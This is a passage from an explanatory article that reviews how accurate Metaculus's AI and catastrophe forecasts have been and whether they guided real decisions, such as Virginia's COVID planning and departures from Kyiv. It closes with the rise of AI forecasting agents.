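The Turing test criterion also had a problem, because the Loebner Prize lapsed after 2019. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as Ambiguous. The weakly general question requires only a test of the same type, so it can still be resolved without the contest, but someone has to judge which tests qualify. A related Metaculus question, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed at 60% with 791 forecasters and then had to wait for a ruling.

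Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder test. Among other things, the system must get through a two-hour conversation in text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The median forecast was 2040 in October 2022 and April 2030 in February 2025. A year later it was April 2033, and in March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. Nobody can score these forecasts until the question resolves.

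### What the reviews found

Several people have checked the questions that did resolve. In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon collected all 259 AI questions for *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* and looked at the community's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life. He found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. On questions about quantities, they were too confident and erred in both directions. In *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?*, Hobbhahn (2022) examined forecasts from December 2020 and January 2021 on 22 questions about computing power, numbers of research papers, state-of-the-art performance and economic measures, and found their accuracy and calibration decent.

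By 2023 there was enough data to argue about how accurate Metaculus's AI forecasts were. One analysis of a subset of the AI questions gave the community prediction a Brier score of 0.237, close to the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Metaculus replied in May with a review of all 152 resolved AI questions. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182. For the other 88, which concerned numbers or dates, the review treated each forecast as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, and averaged their Brier scores. The community scored 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172.

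The crowd clearly knew something, especially about quantities. But its score of 0.207 on the AI questions was much worse than the community's 0.127 across the whole site. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder. This is plausible, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.207 on questions whose true probability is 29%. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on the same 64 questions, and that crowd did worse than the real one nearly a quarter of the time. The data are therefore compatible with good calibration, but 64 questions are too few to rule out much.

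The Metaculus Prediction's results were probably mixed because, by 2023, its algorithm was pushing combined forecasts away from the middle, the reverse of the correction Aguirre had described in 2017. According to one of the review's authors, the community was already overconfident on the numerical AI questions with the worst scores, and the adjustment increased that overconfidence.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, studied 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had resolved. He used a log score on which spreading probability evenly earns zero. The Metaculus Prediction beat that baseline about 70% of the time and averaged 0.701. This was below the 2.17 average for all numerical questions on the site, even though the tournament offered prize money.

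Overall, the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. AI improved faster than forecasters expected on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. Prieto doubted that all of these were good measures of AI progress. One, for example, was the total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

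Other forecasters have since made the same mistake about benchmarks on a larger scale. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts made outside Metaculus by AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) and the public. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people predicted. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment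 and economic output by now.

### From short questions to rare and distant ones

These reviews cover questions that people could settle within a few years. Prieto found that forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than one year ahead, which is encouraging. But some questions in the tournament ran for more than six years, and the results leave out the 42 that had not resolved. By early 2023, only 13 of the site's yes-or-no AI questions had a community forecast from a full year before the answer, and those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. Metaculus warned that a good record across its AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

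The results of short-term questions can help us judge long-term forecasts if the same beliefs lie behind both. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. If benchmarks then rise quickly, that is some reason to trust these people's longer forecasts more, but a weaker one than it looks, because people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who at one point expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark scores indicate.

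The same uncertainty now applies to AI forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions.

Forecasts of rare events are even harder to judge. Metaculus' *By July 1, 2016 will a 'biohacker' create a new life form* was one of the few early questions even loosely related to catastrophe. Its 98 forecasters gave an 11% chance that such an organism would enter the ecosystem, and none did. That result would be only 1.1 times as likely if the true chance were 1% rather than 11%, so it hardly helps distinguish between the two.

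Aguirre's contrast between a 0.01% and a 2% yearly chance of nuclear war has the same difficulty. At 0.01%, the probability of 50 years without a nuclear war is 0.9999⁵⁰, or 99.5%. At 2%, it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. That outcome is therefore 2.7 times as likely under the lower figure. After half a century of such data, someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible would be only 73% confident in the lower one. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 150 years without a nuclear war.

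Scoring gives forecasters little reason to estimate the probability of nuclear war accurately. In a year without a nuclear war, the log score of someone who said 0.01% is only 0.02 higher than that of someone who said 2%. The lower forecast would score much worse only if war happened, and few people would then be checking scores.

Aguirre's answer was to split such events into steps. He told Ronson that he wanted many questions about these steps, covering the different ways a war could start. Forecasts of the early steps do get tested, so if forecasters keep giving 20% to crises that happen half the time, everyone will see that their estimates are too low.

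The later steps mostly go untested. In the four-step route through Estonia from Aguirre's 2016 essay, the last question, whether violence becomes a military conflict, arises only if the first three steps have occurred. With his invented figures of 20%, 50% and 10%, all three would occur in one of every hundred five-year periods. So the method moves most of the untestable judgment into the final step. It still helps, because people can argue about that step separately and will notice when the earlier ones start to happen. The method also needs good forecasts of what will follow if something else happens first. These come first on Alexander's 2026 list of things that AI forecasters have yet to master.

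The 2017 series was an attempt to do the same for AI, but its milestones do not form a chain, so multiplying the chance of an AI winning at StarCraft by the chance of self-driving trucks would not give the chance of human-level AI.

### Who has thought about it

Critch doubted that a crowd could be wise about human extinction when so few people have studied it. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he gave the example of asteroids, which many people list among the threats to human survival because they have seen the films. He said about three minutes of thought should change their minds, since asteroids have behaved the same way for centuries without wiping anyone out. He put the chance of surviving them this century at 99.99%. Other mistakes take an hour to find, and he thought many experts who answer surveys about extinction have never spent that hour.

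Critch also suggested an exercise for predicting dates. Someone who expects the first human-level AI in 2090, from scanning and simulating a human brain, would ask what is happening in 2080. By then the scanners and computers must be nearly good enough, so researchers have probably learned how several regions of the brain work. They could build a machine from those parts without waiting for the full scan. Human-level AI would then arrive before 2090 unless something held it up, and the forecaster has to say what that would be. Critch wanted most AI researchers to do this exercise in small groups every few years and then return to their work.

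A little evidence supports him. In late 2019 and early 2020, Metaculus ran a separate set of AI questions for a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety experts. Prieto found that their average log score on numerical questions was 1.766, far above the 0.701 of the later tournament. But only 11 of these numerical questions had resolved, and they may have been easier than the tournament's. People who have thought about extinction for an hour also have no more of a track record in predicting it than people who haven't.

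### The danger of a trusted forecast

Aguirre didn't spell out what harm a trusted forecast of imminent superintelligence might do, but an obvious possibility is that governments and companies would race to build it first.

Critch argued for releasing such a forecast gradually because many people might be taking similar risks. If a hundred people each publish an idea with an independent 1% chance of causing human extinction, the chance that at least one idea does so is 63%, even though each person had good reason to feel safe. He also warned against assuming that nobody else will reach the same conclusion. Around 2010, his friends were sure that no one in government would see the importance of superintelligence within the decade, but Barack Obama then discussed it in an interview. The case for secrecy is weaker if others will soon make the same forecast anyway.

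In practice, Metaculus kept its AGI forecasts public as the predicted dates moved earlier. A March 2023 post on the EA Forum was titled "Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10". The forecast was as alarming as the one Aguirre had imagined, but its record gave readers much less reason to trust it, and "weakly general" AI only had to pass four modest tests. By 2026 a trusted forecast of this kind would also have been less surprising, because the leaders of AI companies were publicly predicting faster progress than almost anyone else, and Todd found that they had been only a little too optimistic.

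## Whether the forecasts guided decisions, and how Aguirre's view changed, 2020 to 2026

### The pandemic

COVID-19 was the first global emergency in which officials could have used Metaculus. In a May 2020 Scientific American article, *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, Laughlin, Aguirre and Gaia Dempsey, then a consultant to the site, argued that officials should use it. They wrote that people overlook successful precautions because nobody sees the disasters they prevent. Programmers fixed the Y2K bug before it could disrupt computer clocks, which left the impression that there had never been any danger. To choose precautions well, officials need forecasts of what would happen with and without each one.

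Their example was a forecast of total infections worldwide, with a median of 622 million, a 25% chance of fewer than 210 million and a 25% chance of more than 1.6 billion. A health minister who expected a small outbreak could have learned something from this. But the middle half of the forecast covers nearly an eightfold range, and the forecast doesn't compare the effects of, say, closing schools and keeping them open.

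That spring Metaculus also made forecasts for a medical school in El Paso, Texas. Metaculus' *El Paso Series* (2020) offered $1,750 in prizes for models of the local epidemic that other mid-sized cities could reuse.

The best-documented use by a government began a year later, in April 2021, when Virginia's health department and Metaculus launched a tournament called Keep Virginia Safe. In it, 224 people made 14,937 forecasts on 86 questions. The department's COVID-19 teams first described their priorities and what they were unsure about. Metaculus suggested dozens of questions, the department ranked and edited them, and Metaculus wrote the final versions. Staff took the forecasts to planning meetings, along with hospital data and the University of Virginia's epidemic models, and at least once showed them to the governor.

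The most concrete example comes from when the Omicron wave was approaching. The department knew how many hospital beds it had and had models of how many it would need, but it knew little about whether there would be enough staff. Forecasts of the average pay of travel nurses, who take short contracts where hospitals need them, provided some of the missing information. According to Metaculus, these forecasts contributed to key decisions about the hospital workforce.

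The forecasts were fairly accurate. The final median was within 10% of the outcome on 19 of 30 questions about quantities. The forecasts were also well calibrated, since 21 of 43 quantities and dates fell inside the range to which forecasters had given a 50% chance. However, people often make their final forecast when the answer is nearly known, which is too late for planning.

Metaculus acknowledged in its report on the tournament that although some questions were useful in policy discussions, "few were linked directly to policy decisions". It made a stronger claim when advertising the sequel in *Keep Virginia Safe II*, writing that the forecasts had "supported policy decisions". In its own account, *Foresight & Analytics*, the health department names one specific decision, to pause alternative care facilities early in the pandemic, and credits the university's models for it. Still, the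 department ran the second tournament in 2023, so its staff presumably thought the forecasts were worth the effort.

For its *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) worked with Metaculus to design a questionnaire, which 19 specialists answered. The specialists discussed their disagreements at a workshop and could then revise their answers. They gave a 54% chance that the combined peak in hospital admissions for COVID-19, flu and respiratory syncytial virus would be within 20% of the previous winter's. They gave a 28% chance to a lower peak and 18% to a higher one.

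The combined peak was 19.3 admissions per 100,000 people, compared with 21 the winter before, so the most likely scenario happened. But the experts had expected an ordinary or mild flu season, and CDC's *2024-2025 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* describes the season as the first high-severity one since 2017–18. Lower peaks for the other two diseases offset this error in the total. The outlook would have been a good guide for a hospital planning its total number of beds, but not for one deciding how much flu medicine to stock.

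The public did not take part in the questionnaire, so its results are evidence about how Metaculus asks questions, not about its crowd. Separately, eight of the site's Pro Forecasters sent regular forecasts to the CDC that winter, according to *The State of Metaculus* (2025).

### Leaving Kyiv

The clearest case of someone acting on a Metaculus forecast is a private one. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community's forecasts that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022:

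| Date | Chance of invasion |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% |
| 12 February | 65% |
| 19 February | 75% |
| 22 February | 89% |

On 13 February a resident of Kyiv moved to Lviv, in the west of the country, "entirely" because of an online discussion of the forecasts and the Metaculus estimates. In a comment reproduced in *When has forecasting been useful for you*, the person added that moving early avoided "an enormous hassle" and possibly much worse. Aguirre told AXRP in February 2025 that he thought some people had left Ukraine because of the forecast, but that not many people take Metaculus that seriously.

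These are anecdotes, though the Kyiv resident gives an exact date and reason and was still in Lviv when writing. The forecast was also ahead of local opinion. *Predicting a global catastrophe* cites a poll taken three days before the invasion in which only 35% of Ukrainians expected one. The forecast added less in the last week. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* noted at the time that President Biden had said he was convinced Russia had decided to attack, so anyone who believed him already had reason to expect an invasion. The forecast was most useful in January, when many Russia specialists still thought the consequences of invading would deter Putin.

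A reader of *I left Russia on March 8*, another emigrant's account, asked why such forecasts should work in a war, when the people who know most are in danger or cannot use classified information. The emigrant replied that public evidence had been enough for a good forecast, even though the invasion plans were secret.

If being caught in Kyiv would be ten times as bad for a family as moving, and moving would avoid the whole loss, the family should leave once the chance of invasion is above 10%. On those figures, they should have left in December, when the forecast was 35%, and the later increases should not have changed their decision.

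### "Surprisingly little"

When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked how useful Metaculus had been to FLI, Aguirre answered, "Surprisingly little." He said that once people have defined a question carefully enough for everyone to agree on what it means, it hardly ever matters whether the answer is 70% or 80%, except perhaps to a hedge fund. The forecasts also seldom surprised him, and he could think of very few cases in which he believed something was 90% likely and the Metaculus forecast was 10%.

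Aguirre had found the work before the forecast more valuable than the forecast itself. That work meant asking which decision he faced and what he needed to know to make it, then turning that into questions with definite answers. He also found it worthwhile to keep track of who predicts well.

Forecasts of 70% and 80% often lead to the same decision. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the loss is above C/L. Moving from 70% to 80% therefore matters only for precautions that cost between 70% and 80% of the loss, and few people consider precautions that expensive. Moving from 1% to 10% matters for any precaution that costs between 1% and 10% of the loss. If the costs of possible precautions, as fractions of the loss, are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to 100%, the move from 1% to 10% changes about 17 times as many decisions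 as the move from 70% to 80%.

Aguirre made the same exception. He called the gap between 1% and 10% huge and said that people who don't think about probabilities all the time fail to appreciate it. His other exceptions were the Ukraine war and the arrival of AGI. He said that a forecast of AGI in 2030 instead of 2035 makes quite a big difference to what people in AI safety think about. This is plausible, since an eight-year research programme begun in 2025 could finish before 2035 but not before 2030. But Metaculus's median for its harder AGI question moved by three years in the twelve months after the interview, so anyone who had planned around it would soon have had to revise their plans.

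FLI may also have had little use for the forecasts because its main positions don't depend on them. By 2025 it wanted a pause in AGI development and compulsory licences for the most powerful systems. Aguirre's essay from that year, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes limits on computing power among other measures, and he has defended them by arguing that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. That argument is equally strong whether superintelligence is five or ten years away.

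GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, had an experience like Aguirre's. It makes forecasts about its own grants, and it worked with Metaculus to get outside opinions on them (GiveWell, 2024). Three GiveWell researchers judged the forecasters' comments without seeing who wrote them. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, the most useful comments brought new evidence, criticised GiveWell's approach or models, or pointed out unclear reasoning. The exercise therefore gave a funder something useful besides probabilities, though this doesn't show that the probabilities were useless, because the researchers judged only the comments.

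Aguirre had also wanted to find people who are good at predicting. Metaculus's first forecasting contest with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates led to several job offers, and more than 17,000 people registered for the second in early 2025.

Metaculus may not have found forecasting much help in its own decisions. An anonymous commenter in *When has forecasting been useful for you*, who claimed to have been at the company, wrote that it had tried several times to use forecasting for internal decisions and still didn't. Nobody has confirmed this, and a small company may have had too few questions worth the effort.

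### Who pays

The forecasts are free to read. Metaculus is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it has depended heavily on grants. Open Philanthropy lists five grants to Metaculus, totalling about $11.9 million. The largest, $5.5 million in May 2022, was meant to give the funder, its grantees and many others better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens, according to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development* (2022). The US National Science Foundation has supported the respiratory disease forecasts, and Metaculus also offers to run tournaments for organisations.

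In June 2024 Metaculus's chief executive, Deger Turan, announced that the company would publish its code. Turan (2024), in *Open Sourcing Metaculus*, explained that it had held back partly because forecasters might find ways to game the system, and that the new scoring rules had since run without trouble. He invited researchers to test their own methods of combining forecasts on Metaculus's data, but said that the company might keep some products for paying customers. Metaculus released the code in October. By early 2025 a third of the code's contributors came from outside the company, and a dozen organisations had made their own copies. It is unclear from this whether any of them were running the program, which a commenter on Turan's announcement had warned would be hard for others to do because of its size.

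### From predictions to decisions

In July 2025 Aguirre gave a fuller account in *AI*, an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking (Greenberg, 2025). He called Metaculus "a little bit of a Wikipedia of the future". Wikipedia contains mistakes, but it is a good place to find out what people generally accept. Similarly, he said, nobody can be sure how accurate Metaculus's AI forecasts will be, but almost nobody will find better ones elsewhere. Anyone who doubts this can make predictions on the site for a while and see who does better.

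The comparison with Wikipedia is fair for questions that resolve soon but too generous for distant ones, because readers can't yet check a forecast for 2040 the way they can check an article by following its references.

Greenberg asked why forecasting had been less useful than its enthusiasts expected. Aguirre answered that a prediction is an essential part of a decision but "a surprisingly small part of the job". He said people have a system for making predictions, but no comparable system for setting goals, working out which predictions they need and using them. They also often need many answers quickly, about details that no existing question quite covers.

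In these interviews, Aguirre still makes much of the case he made in 2016, including that a public record is the reason to trust a forecaster. He also still cares about differences as large as those the Concerned Scientist asked about in his essay. But he no longer expects better predictions to lead to better decisions without a good deal of other work.

By 2025 Aguirre also valued the precise wording of a question more than the forecast. In 2017 he had treated such wording as a requirement for a good forecast. He had once broken nuclear war into steps to calculate its probability, but now he thought that breaking up a problem was useful "almost independent of how those things actually turn out".

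An earlier analysis on the EA Forum, by someone who had forecast on Metaculus since 2020, reached a similar conclusion about questions. It argued that a forecast can affect an important decision only if someone writes a question that bears on the decision, the forecast is accurate and trusted, and the people deciding are willing to use it. The writer doubted that unwillingness was the main problem among effective altruists, and blamed the questions and the lack of effort put into answering them. Many questions only asked forecasters to extend a trend. Others would have taken as much work to answer as a research report, and few people will do that much for one question among hundreds.

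The writer's remedy was to start from a disagreement. If one person expects transformative AI by 2030 and another expects it after 2100, they can look for a near-term event on which their predictions also differ. The outcome would then be evidence about whose view of the world is better.

Good questions and willing officials may not be enough for forecasts to guide decisions. Virginia's health department helped choose the questions, received decent forecasts and took them to its meetings, yet few of the questions were tied to decisions. This fits Aguirre's explanation better than the EA Forum's. There seems to have been no agreement beforehand about what the department would do if a forecast came out high or low.

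Metaculus has tried to make its forecasts more useful for decisions. Its AGI readiness index combines forecasts on many smaller questions, giving each a weight and marking whether a higher figure is good or bad. Someone still has to choose the weights, and a government can't work out what to do from the total alone. Before the 2024 US election, Metaculus also asked forecasters what would happen under each possible winner. They gave very different chances of Russian territorial gains in Ukraine depending on who won. Conditional forecasts like these are closer to what decision-makers need.

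### AI forecasters

Aguirre told Greenberg that AI would supply the quick and detailed answers. He expected AI competitors to be about as accurate as Metaculus "if not now, very soon", and to answer any well-posed question instantly. He said this would replace what Metaculus currently does, and he hoped Metaculus would be doing something new by then. He doubted AI could be much more accurate than Metaculus on very complicated questions.

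He was right about the timing. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test comparing AI with superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also describes AI agents' results in the Metaculus Cup, a recurring tournament. An agent from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, came third in the spring. On 20 August a bot called laertes led the summer edition with 660.6 points, 6% ahead of the best human, and bots held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

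The bots have an advantage partly because they can do a lot of research quickly and keep doing it. De Neufville writes that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Cup rankings add up points across questions, so they reward entrants that research every question and keep every forecast up to date. The same abilities would be useful to someone who needs a hundred forecasts by tomorrow.

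By November, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. Hiring a team of superforecasters, by comparison, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The EA Forum analysis offered little hope for answering large numbers of small questions, because each took so much work to write and needed its own crowd. AI forecasters change part of that analysis because they don't need a crowd.

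Making forecasts easier to produce doesn't supply the structure that Aguirre found missing. De Neufville thinks the hard part may now be using forecasts, because a person making a decision needs to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. A single probability doesn't provide that information. A decision-maker can at least get answers to follow-up questions from an AI, which isn't possible with the median of several hundred people's forecasts.

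Forecasting remains weak on AI, the subject Aguirre cares about most. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it soon did.

Conditional forecasts are also largely untested. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on them about a year before Alexander's article, it did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters and expected a better measurement within a few months.

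Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who is choosing what to do. For example, forecasters might correctly say that deaths will be higher if a government closes schools. The reason may be that governments close schools when an outbreak is already bad, in which case closing them could still save lives. A forecaster can reduce this problem by comparing cases in which the outbreak, the hospitals and everything else relevant are the same. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask people to forecast, but an AI could forecast them all at extra cost.

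Checking the answers is harder, because researchers can't rerun a pandemic with the schools open to see what would have changed. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. A game is easier to forecast than a country, but it lets them measure how much accuracy an AI loses when they ask it what a particular action would change rather than what will happen.
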